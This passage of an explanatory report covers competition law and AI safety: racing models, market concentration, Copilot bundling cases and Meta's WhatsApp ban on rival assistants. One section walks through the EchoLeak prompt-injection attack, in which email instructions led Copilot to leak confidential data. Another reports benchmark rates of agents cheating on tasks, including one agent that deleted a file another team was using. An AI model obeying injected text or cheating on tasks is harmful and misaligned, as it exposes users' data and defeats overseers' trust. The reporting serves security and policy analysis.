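| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, since a strong team expects to win anyway. Five teams are less likely to all be weak, so extra teams slightly reduce the danger when skill matters a lot. When every team knows every other team's capability as well as its own, the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. Extra teams usually narrow that lead, and the risk rises from 12.0 to 26.5 percent.

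Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, sharing technology, and encouraging teams to merge, which they consider the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Merger law exists to restrain that last step. Anyone who treated the model as a complete account of AI development would have to regard merger control as a safety hazard.

The model is far from complete, though. A commenter on *AI Arms Race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The paper lists possible refinements, such as enmity that varies between teams and a race that unfolds gradually. The model also has no customers who leave after a bad experience and no courts that award damages. Its disaster ruins every team equally, which may be true of an AI that escapes control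 but not of Tern's assistant giving a child dangerous dieting advice.

How much risk teams take also depends heavily on enmity, or how much each would hate to see another succeed. In the no-information case, teams that don't mind who wins take every precaution, however many of them there are. An antitrust authority can count the firms in a market, but that count doesn't measure the enmity between them.

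### The claim that concentration makes AI unsafe

Narechania and Sitaraman argue for the opposite link, suggesting that some familiar complaints about AI, including bias and weak privacy, may partly result from market structure. In their account, a firm that controls something scarce in a lower layer, such as data or computing power, uses that control against rivals that make applications, for instance by charging them more or favoring its own product. Investors then avoid funding new rivals because they expect the large firm to crush them. With few competitors left, the firm has less reason to spend money on accuracy.

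One of their hypothetical examples is a cancer diagnosis program that takes over its market because its owner holds data nobody else can get. The owner can then charge more and spend less on accuracy, since hospitals have no reasonable alternative. Another is a biased facial recognition system sold by a company that has shut out its competitors and left the police with nothing else to buy.

They also argue that studying the layers helps a regulator decide where to act. If an application gives poor results because of bad training data, a rule for companies that process data may do more good than one for the application.

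They prefer remedies that work in advance. Governments could stop a cloud company from owning applications, make it treat all customers alike, require products to work together, or offer a public alternative. They consider antitrust suits necessary but too slow, and too narrow after decades of unfavorable rulings. A plaintiff who complains of below-cost pricing, for example, must show that the defendant was likely to recover its losses later.

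The paper explicitly does not claim that competition or regulation is sure to cure bias, and it presents changes to market structure as a complement to direct rules. It also acknowledges that some measures against misuse, such as licensing everyone who uses a model, could make it harder for new firms to enter.

The argument depends on buyers being able to recognize a safer product, which is often hard with AI assistants. It does not directly contradict the racing model, because that model is about the rush to finish first, while Narechania and Sitaraman are mainly concerned with what a firm does once its customers have no alternative. A developer could cut its testing short to beat a rival, then neglect the product after the rival has closed.

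### The claim that safety rules protect incumbents

In June 2026 Amodei proposed binding rules modeled on aircraft certification. Every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

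Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has made a similar charge against AI companies more generally.

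The economic argument behind these accusations doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Like Tern's dieting safeguard, mandatory testing could cost a small developer far more per customer than a large one. The small developer may also have nothing to sell while it waits for the results, whereas the large one can keep selling its previous model. If the examiners borrow their methods from the leading developers, those developers will already know how to pass.

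Amodei provides some evidence for the critics. He writes that when Anthropic sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95 percent of its compliance effort. A company with fewer staff would presumably find such a list even harder to manage. His proposal includes safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, but none against examiners who favor established companies.

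Size thresholds weaken the accusation. A start-up like Fixby would need no test, because it trains no large model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and also have annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei's essay mentions only a threshold for computing power, which a well-funded newcomer could pass with its first large model, before it had earned anything. So the proposal would probably have little effect on small companies that build applications. The critics' case is much stronger for new frontier developers, the firms most likely to challenge Anthropic.

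These thresholds can make a safety law look like a competition law. The EU's AI Act also uses one, but Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* says the act takes a "risk approach" and "not a market power approach".

Even if Anthropic would profit from mandatory testing, the tests might prevent serious harm. Judging a testing law means comparing the harm it prevents with the competition it reduces. That requires figures on compliance costs by company size and on how many new developers enter the market before and after the law takes effect.

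### Evidence from garages and hospitals

Economists have tested the link between competition and safety more thoroughly in other industries. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests conducted between 2007 and 2010 at 11,423 licensed facilities, mostly garages, in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages had to compete in other ways. They profited mainly from repairs. Customers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year, which gave garages a reason to pass cars.

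The researchers counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. One extra rival raised the chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, about 1 in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers allowed for mileage, age, model and neighborhood.

The researchers did not see anyone cheat, so they had to rule out innocent explanations. Garages in crowded areas might simply have learned more tricks from each other. But 442 facilities tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. These facilities were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Among ordinary garages, competition had a larger effect on cars from 2000 or earlier, because the rules made it easier for a mechanic to erase their fault records just before the test. Competition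 also increased leniency more at newly opened garages than at established ones.

English hospitals provide evidence for the other side. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) studied a 2006 government policy to make public hospitals compete. According to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, the reforms gave every patient a choice of five hospitals and paid the hospitals fixed prices. Before that, local health authorities had bargained with hospitals over price and volume.

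The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how results changed in areas where competition was feasible and in areas where it was not. As an invented example, suppose deaths fell from 10 to 8 per hundred patients in towns with several hospitals nearby, and from 10 to 9 in towns with only one. Better medicine would explain the shared drop of 1 per hundred, and competition could explain the extra drop of 1 in the towns with several hospitals. Their 2010 working paper used records from 162 hospitals, with about 68,000 discharges a year at each. Patients in the more competitive areas were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

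Prices were fixed in both industries, so providers competed on whatever else customers cared about. This improved safety only where customers wanted it. Patients wanted to survive, but drivers wanted to pass the emissions test, and mostly other people breathed their exhaust.

Findings from broader research also conflict. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* found that firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. It also found that misconduct significantly hurt a firm's later performance only if the firm faced such pressure. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found fierce competition led carmakers to cheat more.

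An AI assistant can resemble either the hospital or the garage. Fixby's customers don't want to breathe poisonous gas, so they would choose a safer home-repair assistant if they could identify one. Someone who buys an agent to finish a job quickly may care much less whether it damages a stranger's computer in the process. Competition would probably do more to protect Fixby's customers than to protect the stranger.

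### Evidence from AI developers

The developers' own policies show that they expect their rivals to affect their precautions. In its charter, as Felstead quotes it, OpenAI says it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. In the racing model's terms, OpenAI is promising to reduce enmity near the end of the race.

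Other clauses, by contrast, support the claim that rivalry can weaken safety. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than that developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed for lower safeguards in a similar situation, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger, and the company promised to press the US government for regulation if this happened. Both clauses only give permission, and they are not evidence that either company has used it.

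Independent test results allow a comparison between developers. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this benchmark uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with figures from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

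| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These companies compete for many of the same customers, so market structure can't by itself explain why one model cheated almost eighty times as often as another. Company size doesn't explain it either. Google is among the largest companies in the industry, and its own three models range from 8.0 percent, a fairly good score, to 62.8 percent, the worst in the table.

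The results do not rule out an effect of competition on safety. If rivalry had made every developer twice as careless, the ranking would look the same. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to compare markets with different numbers of competitors, or one market before and after a competitor arrived, as the hospital study did. Cheating on tasks is also only one hazard, and a low score is little evidence of how an assistant treats a depressed teenager.

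Published scores may still change the market. If business customers start choosing agents partly by how rarely they cheat, developers will have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, and the AI market will become a little more like the hospital market.

### Why a causal link does not prove a case

The most common mistake is to treat evidence of one harm as proof of the other because a theory connects them. A commentator shows that a company dominates its market and concludes that its assistant must be dangerous. Another shows that an assistant is dangerous and concludes that its maker must have too much power or too many rivals, depending on the commentator's theory.

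Such a theory proves little about a particular company. Suppose that 10 percent of assistants in competitive markets are unsafe, compared with 20 percent in concentrated ones. Concentration would then double the risk, which would matter to a legislature, but 80 percent of the assistants in concentrated markets would still be safe. An authority that had proved only that Wardbook dominates the market for patient records would have no safety case about its new assistant until somebody checked the assistant's summaries and found the missing allergies.

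Even if some AI companies exaggerate dangers to keep out smaller competitors, as critics allege, that would not make their products safe.

A case from the car industry involved both kinds of harm. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning fluid in diesel cars, and had avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. A smaller tank leaves more room for luggage but provides less fluid for each mile, so the car pollutes more. The Commission had to prove that the companies had restricted competition. It did not have to prove that the exhaust had made anyone ill, but a person with asthma who sued the carmakers would still have to prove that the exhaust had harmed them.

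## Bundled AI assistants

A software company that adds an AI assistant to a popular product is bundling, or supplying two products together. If it also refuses to sell the original product alone, it is tying. Both are usually legal, but a bundle can lead to a competition case if it shuts out rival assistants, a consumer case if it misleads buyers about the price, and a safety case if the assistant is dangerous. All three concerns have come up since Microsoft built its assistant, Copilot, into Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook.

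### When a bundle becomes an illegal tie

European law on tying comes largely from an earlier Microsoft case. In 2004 the European Commission fined the company €497 million, partly for supplying Windows only with its own media player, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2007. An illegal tie has these elements:

1. The two products are separate, meaning that enough customers would want one without the other.
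2. The company dominates the market for the first product.
3. Customers have no real choice to take the first product alone.
4. The tie forecloses rivals in the market for the second product.
5. The company has no sufficient justification.

For a tie to be illegal, the company needs market power only over the first product. If Wardbook, the fictional supplier of patient records software to most of a country's hospitals, tied its assistant to that software, the tie could be illegal even if Wardbook had never sold an assistant before.

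In the media player case, the Commission found a threat to competition even though Windows users paid nothing extra and could install another player. It did so because Microsoft's player was on almost every new computer, which gave music and film companies a reason to prepare their files for it. An assistant that users are free to ignore could therefore still form part of an illegal tie. The remedy, which required Microsoft to offer Windows without the player, achieved little. Microsoft could charge the same price for that version, and almost nobody bought it.

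US courts condemn some ties under the per se rule, but only if the plaintiff shows market power over the product to which the other is tied. In *Jefferson Parish* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a hospital with about 30 percent of local patients did not have enough market power. In 2001 a federal appeals court applied the more lenient rule of reason to Microsoft's tying of its browser to Windows, because adding a function to platform software may improve it. It is unclear whether an office suite counts as a platform for this purpose.

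A company can also use its prices to get nearly the same effect as tying. Suppose Wardbook charges €95 per user for its records software alone and €100 with the assistant, which costs €20 per user to run. A hospital that declines the assistant saves only €5, so a rival with the same costs would have to sell its own assistant at a loss to compete. Economists call this comparison the discount attribution test because it attributes the whole bundle discount to the second product. If Wardbook charged €70 for the records software alone, the hospital would save €30 and an efficient rival could compete.

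Even a small company can mislead buyers about a bundle. Fixby, the home-repair start-up, could add a cooking assistant, raise its price and hide the old plan. If the cooking assistant then told users to eat undercooked chicken, they would have a product-risk complaint. The bundle would be relevant to that complaint because it exposed people who only wanted help with home repairs to the cooking advice.

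### The Australian case about Copilot

On 27 October 2025 Australia's ACCC sued Microsoft in the Federal Court for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million subscribers to its Personal and Family plans. Microsoft had added Copilot to those plans a year earlier. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family, according to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*.

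Microsoft told subscribers with automatic renewal about the change in two emails and a blog post. The ACCC alleges that these messages made it appear that subscribers could only pay the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also had "Classic" plans, with the old features at the old price and no Copilot, but the messages did not mention them. Subscribers could find a Classic plan only by choosing to cancel on the account page and continuing to the next screen. The ACCC learned of this partly from reports from consumers and discussions on Reddit.

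If all 2.7 million subscribers had paid the increase for one year, they would have paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million in total. Their loss from the alleged deception would be smaller, because some would have chosen Copilot anyway. The ACCC wants penalties, an injunction and compensation for consumers. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If that benefit cannot be calculated, 30 percent of Microsoft's adjusted turnover during the breach is used in place of the tripled benefit.

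In November 2025 Microsoft apologized to Australian subscribers for not being clearer and offered refunds to those who switched to a Classic plan. The ACCC's account records no judgment or penalty, so its claims remain allegations.

Britain's CMA opened its consumer case about the same plans on 27 July 2026. It has made no finding and promises an update by the end of the year (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). Stanciuc reports that a Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it.

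### What a competition case would need

The ACCC's case is about what Microsoft told its customers, so the ACCC can win without defining a market. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said that there are "limited substitutes" for the 365 package. She made this remark, which sounds like an accusation of market power, to explain why few people would cancel lightly, and so why many would never reach the screen with the Classic plan.

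Section 46 of Australia's Competition and Consumer Act, which the ACCC also enforces, prohibits a company with substantial market power from acting in a way that has the purpose or likely effect of substantially lessening competition. It does not list the elements of tying, but a case under this section would need similar evidence.

| Element of tying | What the consumer case already offers | What a competition case would need in addition |
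|---|---|---|
| Separate products | Microsoft sold plans with and without Copilot | Little, since many people buy an assistant by itself |
| Power over the first product | The chair's remark about limited substitutes | A defined market and Microsoft's share of it, taking account of free products such as Google Docs |
| No real choice | The Classic plan appeared only after a subscriber began to cancel | Figures on how many people knew about the plan and how many switched |
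| Foreclosure | Nothing | Evidence that subscribers gave up other assistants, or never tried them, and that this weakened Microsoft's rivals |
| No sufficient justification | Nothing | An answer to whatever Microsoft says about cost, quality and security |

Foreclosure would be the hardest element to prove. Someone who pays for Copilot can still open another assistant in a web browser, and may prefer it. Microsoft could have overcharged millions of people without taking any customers from rivals.

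The Classic plan helps the ACCC's case but complicates a tying claim. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the plan from customers, whereas a rival claiming tying would have to show that customers had no real choice. Both could be true if hardly anyone found the plan. Subscribers who knew about it could decline Copilot and spend the A$50 they saved on another assistant. Those who thought they could avoid paying for Copilot only by giving up Word and Excel would save nothing by ignoring it, so any rival would be competing with an assistant that seemed free. A competition authority could therefore use Microsoft's emails as evidence too, but it would also need sales and usage data.

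### Competition inquiries into Copilot

Britain's CMA began investigating on 14 May 2026 whether Microsoft has strategic market status in business software. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) covers Copilot's features in Word, Excel and other programs. The CMA is examining whether Microsoft's bundles, default settings and technical connections make it hard for customers to choose other suppliers, particularly when Microsoft adds AI tools to packages that customers already have. The investigation covers businesses and public bodies but excludes products for individual consumers. The CMA's two Copilot inquiries therefore concern different customers and different laws, and neither is a competition case about the Personal and Family plans.

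On 16 October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA found Microsoft had a "strong position" in every area it examined and that customers faced barriers to switching. The CMA has not yet decided whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on a "level playing field". Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says customers can use all its products, including Copilot, alongside competing ones. The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

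The CMA can give Microsoft strategic market status without finding that it broke the law. It must show that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. It must also look at least five years ahead, a long time when AI agents may change how people use office software. If the CMA confirms the status, it can impose rules to prevent future harm without proving past harm, provided the rules are effective and proportionate. For example, it could require Microsoft to offer a package without Copilot even if it had not proved that including Copilot shut out any competitor.

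Respondents disagreed about Microsoft's power. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) cited an estimate by the research company Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77 percent of the market for online business productivity software, and objected that many Microsoft 365 customers get Copilot Chat free. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, a critic of Microsoft's licensing terms, wants the designation to include Copilot. ITIF, a US think tank, argues in *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that Microsoft clearly has no substantial power in Copilot's own field. That is a reason to leave Copilot out of the designation, but would be no defense to a tying claim, which depends on Microsoft's power over Word, Excel and its other productivity software.

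In the EU, the closest case concerns Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages. Slack, a rival, complained in 2020 that Microsoft had tied Teams to its office suites. Microsoft began selling suites without Teams in Europe in 2023, but the European Commission said in 2024 that this was not enough. In September 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell the suites without Teams at suitably lower prices, make rival programs work better with its own, and let customers take their data elsewhere. The CMA notes that Microsoft applies the commitments worldwide, although they are not legally enforceable in Britain. The CMA's May 2026 list of the main foreign measures on Microsoft's business software included no European case about Copilot itself.

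The US FTC has been conducting a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft since late 2024. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was questioning the company's competitors about Microsoft's cloud, software and AI products, including how it bundles them. The FTC had not sued Microsoft at that point. All these inquiries are separate from the disputes over Meta AI in WhatsApp and Google's contracts for Gemini, which concern distribution.

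### A security flaw and the effect of defaults

An assistant that can read a user's email and documents can also leak them. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. The attack worked in four steps:

1. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for the assistant. The email worded them as if for a human reader, which helped it pass Microsoft's filter.
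2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with other relevant material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker through a Microsoft service that the browser was set to trust.

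The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. Aim reported the flaw in January. Microsoft rated it critical, finished repairing it on its own servers in May, and said that it had affected no customers.

The flaw was in a version that businesses chose to buy as an add-on for $30 per user a month. Microsoft has distributed other versions by default. In January 2025 it said that Copilot would become available to most of its 84 million consumer subscribers, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*. That September it announced it would automatically install the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers that had its office programs, except in the European Economic Area. Installing the app does not by itself expose an inbox, because what the assistant can read depends on the user's license and settings.

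An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a default. Larkdesk, an imaginary office suite, has 20 million users. Its new email assistant has a flaw like EchoLeak, which an attacker can use only against people who ask the assistant questions. If Larkdesk leaves the assistant off by default, 5 percent of users turn it on, and 90 percent of those use it. If Larkdesk turns it on for everyone, 90 percent leave it on, and 30 percent of those use it.

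opt-in: 20 million × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.9 million people exposed

default: 20 million × 0.90 × 0.30 = 5.4 million people exposed

The default exposes six times as many people. If the flaw also affected people who had the assistant turned on but never used it, the default would expose eighteen times as many, 18 million rather than 1 million.

Exposure also depends on how long the flaw lasts. Suppose Larkdesk can send a repair to everyone within 5 days, while people who buy similar assistants from many small suppliers take 60 days on average to install a repair. The table shows the number of people exposed multiplied by the number of days the flaw lasts.

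| Arrangement | People exposed | Person-days if a repair is ready at once | Person-days if writing the repair takes 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkdesk's assistant, on by default | 5.4 million | 27 million | 675 million |
| Larkdesk's assistant, opt-in | 0.9 million | 4.5 million | 112.5 million |
| Separate suppliers' assistants, opt-in | 0.9 million | 54 million | 162 million |

If a repair is ready immediately, the default causes half as much exposure as the separate suppliers, even though it reaches six times as many people. But if the repair takes four months to write, as EchoLeak's roughly did, the default causes about four times as much. Person-days are only a rough guide to harm, because attackers may not discover a flaw before the company repairs it. Still, the benefit of central updates doesn't require a default, since Larkdesk's opt-in version gets the same updates and has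 the lowest exposure in both columns.

Defaults also matter to the US unfairness test, which asks in part whether users could have avoided the harm. Someone who turned on an assistant after reading a clear warning about leaks had a chance to avoid them, unlike someone who didn't know it was on or couldn't find the switch.

### The case for bundling

The simplest argument for bundling an assistant is that it costs less than selling one separately. A company that already has a customer's payment details and software on the customer's computer spends little to add another product. Suppose that 30 of every 100 subscribers want an assistant and would otherwise pay A$200 a year for a separate one. If the company adds an assistant to every subscription for an extra A$50 a year, those 30 save A$150 each, or A$4,500 in total. The other 70 have no use for it and lose A$50 each, or A$3,500 in total.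 Subscribers gain A$1,000 overall, although most of them are worse off.

If all 100 subscribers can see a cheaper plan without the assistant, the 30 still save A$4,500 and the 70 lose nothing. The lower cost is therefore a good argument for offering the bundle, but not for hiding the cheaper plan. Rival assistant makers lose 30 customers either way, but that would matter under competition law only if the company was dominant and the bundle prevented equally efficient rivals from competing.

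Another argument for bundling is that one supplier can test the assistant with every version of its other programs, and customers know whom to call when something breaks. The CMA accepts that integration can improve security and performance, but is concerned that Microsoft's own products may get better access to data and interfaces than competing products do. Equal access would let rivals offer well-integrated assistants too, but it would also let more companies access confidential email, and each would need checking. A supplier does not need to charge for the assistant automatically or turn it on without asking in order to integrate it well and issue security updates quickly.

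A clearly advertised, cheaper plan without the assistant would help in all three kinds of case. Subscribers would know what they were paying for, rivals could compete for the money saved, and fewer people would have an assistant they never wanted. It would not fix a flaw in the assistant for those who kept it. An order would also have to specify how long the plan must last and who can buy it. Subscription Insider notes that Microsoft closed its Personal and Family plans without AI to new subscribers, and let existing ones switch to a Classic plan only for a limited time.

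## Exclusive distribution and blocked access

People often use AI assistants through something they already have, such as a phone, a browser or a messaging app. Under an exclusive distribution deal, the company that controls such a channel carries or favors one supplier's product. Microsoft, for example, used to have the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models on its cloud. A company that owns both a channel and an assistant can also block rival assistants from the channel.

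Exclusive distribution deals are common and usually lawful. A phone maker can charge an assistant's developer more to be the only assistant on its home screen, and may then lower the phone's price. The developer may also work harder to fit its assistant to the phone if competitors can't use the results. Rivals can bid for the place when the contract ends. The deal becomes a competition problem when it keeps rivals from reaching the customers they need.

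### The arithmetic of a default

Suppose the developer of Pellan, an invented AI assistant, pays phone makers to make Pellan the only assistant on their phones at purchase. The contracts cover 60 percent of phones, and 80 percent of the people who buy those phones keep the default.

0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

Rivals therefore cannot easily reach about 48 percent of users. These users can still download another assistant, and some will use one in a web browser while leaving Pellan on the phone.

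Many of them might have chosen Pellan anyway. Suppose 50 percent of buyers pick Pellan on phones outside the contracts, where they choose from a list. If the two groups of buyers are otherwise alike, the contracts changed the choice of only 30 in every 100 buyers of the covered phones.

0.60 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.18

The contracts then account for 18 of the 48 percent of all users, and Pellan's popularity accounts for the other 30. Rivals would cite the 48 percent figure against Pellan, which would respond with the 18 percent figure.

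Neither number is enough to decide the case. US courts rarely condemn an exclusive deal that closes off less than about 40 percent of a market, although the appeals court in the Microsoft browser case said in 2001 that a monopolist's contracts can be illegal below that level. In the EU, Article 102 applies only if Pellan is dominant. Under Article 101, a general exemption protects many exclusive deals that last no more than five years, provided neither company has more than 30 percent of its market.

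An authority would also have to show that the remaining 52 percent of users are not enough for rivals to compete. A rival that needs a tenth of all users to cover the cost of its model could find them in that group, unless several other rivals need the same people. A contract that phone makers can end with a month's notice harms competition less than one that lasts five years. Pellan could then try to justify the deal, for example by showing that its payments made phones cheaper.

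### Meta AI and the ban on rivals in WhatsApp

Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025, with a button that users could ignore but not remove. Italy's AGCM opened an abuse-of-dominance case over this in July. The complaint resembled the tying claims about Microsoft. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* finds it highly plausible that people want messaging apps and assistants separately, since several companies sell paid assistants on their own. It says the most interesting question is whether people could get WhatsApp without Meta AI.

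Rival assistants were still on WhatsApp at that point. They used the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets a company's software send and receive messages in the app. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026), citing the European Commission's decision, reports that Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. The assistant Luzia joined in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in the autumn of 2024, ChatGPT that December and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies to users.

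On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar general-purpose assistants from the interface. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. Other businesses, such as online travel agents, could still talk to their customers through WhatsApp.

The AGCM added the new terms to its case in November (Wolters Kluwer, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*) and ordered Meta to suspend them in December. The case therefore covers both the placement of Meta AI and the exclusion of its rivals, and ending the exclusion would not remove the Meta AI button.

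The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. In February it sent Meta a statement of objections, which formally sets out the accusations and lets the company reply. The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) left Italy out because the AGCM had already acted there. Ribera, the competition commissioner, later dated the objections to 6 March, but Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* gives 9 February, which fits the order of events.

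Meta replaced the ban with a fee on 4 March 2026. It readmitted the assistants but charged them between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. For a user who receives ten replies a day, the cost over 30 days would be:

300 × €0.0490 = €14.70

300 × €0.1323 = €39.69

A paid subscription to an assistant often costs about €20 a month, and most people use the free versions. At the higher rate, WhatsApp fees could exceed the subscription revenue even for a paying customer. For someone who asked one question a day, the fees would be between €1.47 and €3.97 a month, which a subscription could cover but a free service might not.

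In April the European Commission sent Meta further objections and said it intended to order the company to restore the old conditions. According to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, the Commission added Italy to its case the same month, and a hearing took place on 5 May. Around the time of the hearing, Meta argued that a small French bakery taking croissant orders on WhatsApp would end up "picking up the tab for OpenAI", as PYMNTS reported. But under the prices in force since November 2024, businesses paid mainly for messages they started, such as advertisements, and not for answering a customer who wrote first, so the bakery's replies were free on the same basis as ChatGPT's. Meta's argument is stronger if an assistant sends thousands of times as many replies as a bakery and so costs more to carry.

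The Interaction Company of California, which makes one of the excluded assistants, told the press before the hearing that Meta wanted to reserve WhatsApp for its own AI. Meta offered to restore free access for a month from 13 May while it discussed a settlement with the Commission, but an order still followed.

### The Commission's order of 9 June 2026

The order requires Meta to readmit general-purpose assistants to the interface free of charge, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. Meta had five working days to comply. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or June 2029 at the latest. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026.

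The decision involves two markets. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta's power lies in the market for consumer communication applications in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The Commission found that WhatsApp had apparently given Meta a dominant position there since at least January 2023. The harm is in the market for general-purpose AI assistants, where the Commission did not need to find Meta dominant. Meta therefore cannot defend itself by showing that many people have never opened Meta AI if they all use WhatsApp.

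The Commission then had to choose a legal test for blocked access. Under the EU Court of Justice's *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company may normally keep its facilities to itself unless they are indispensable to a rival, with no actual or potential substitute. WhatsApp would probably fail that test, since assistants also have their own apps and websites. In February 2025, the court set a different rule in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to admit an Italian energy company's app for finding and booking charging stations. Clifford Chance (2025) explains that Google Maps did not yet offer those functions but could have added them later. The court held that when a company has developed a platform for others to use, those denied access can challenge the refusal without proving that the platform is indispensable.

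The Commission applied the Android Auto rule to WhatsApp because Meta had built the business interface for third parties and opened it to them. Meta argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, and the Commission answered that "access does not need to be indispensable". Schrepel analyzed 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites the Android Auto judgment. In older cases about companies that cut off an existing customer, the Commission treated the earlier supply as one fact to weigh under the stricter law on refusals, whereas in the WhatsApp decision the earlier access determines which law applies.

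Meta also made the usual argument that forcing a company to share its facilities discourages investment. The Commission replied that Meta had already decided to invest and to grant access. That answer is reasonable for WhatsApp, where the money is already spent, but it hardly addresses investment in future platforms. Some companies may open less of their platforms because they may be unable to close an interface once they have opened it, while they can still rely on *Bronner* if they keep it closed from the start. But start-ups will invest more readily in products for an open platform if its owner can't shut them out once they succeed.

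MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists two more arguments that the Commission rejected. The first was that technical pressures justified the exclusion. Meta had carried the same assistants' traffic until January, and Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the order required no new engineering. The second was that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission treated the fee as equivalent to a refusal, and Ribera said competitors could not sustain it. The decision does not specify a lawful fee. According to Schrepel, the Commission had never before set a price of zero in an order under Article 102, so the final decision could still allow Meta to charge a fee.

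Interim measures require only an infringement "at first sight", a lower standard than a final decision requires, so Meta could still win the main case. The Commission argued that the matter was urgent because people were still choosing their first assistant, which meant small companies could still challenge large ones. Ribera warned that the market could tip towards one supplier before the investigation ended. An excluded start-up might also close, which a later order could not reverse.

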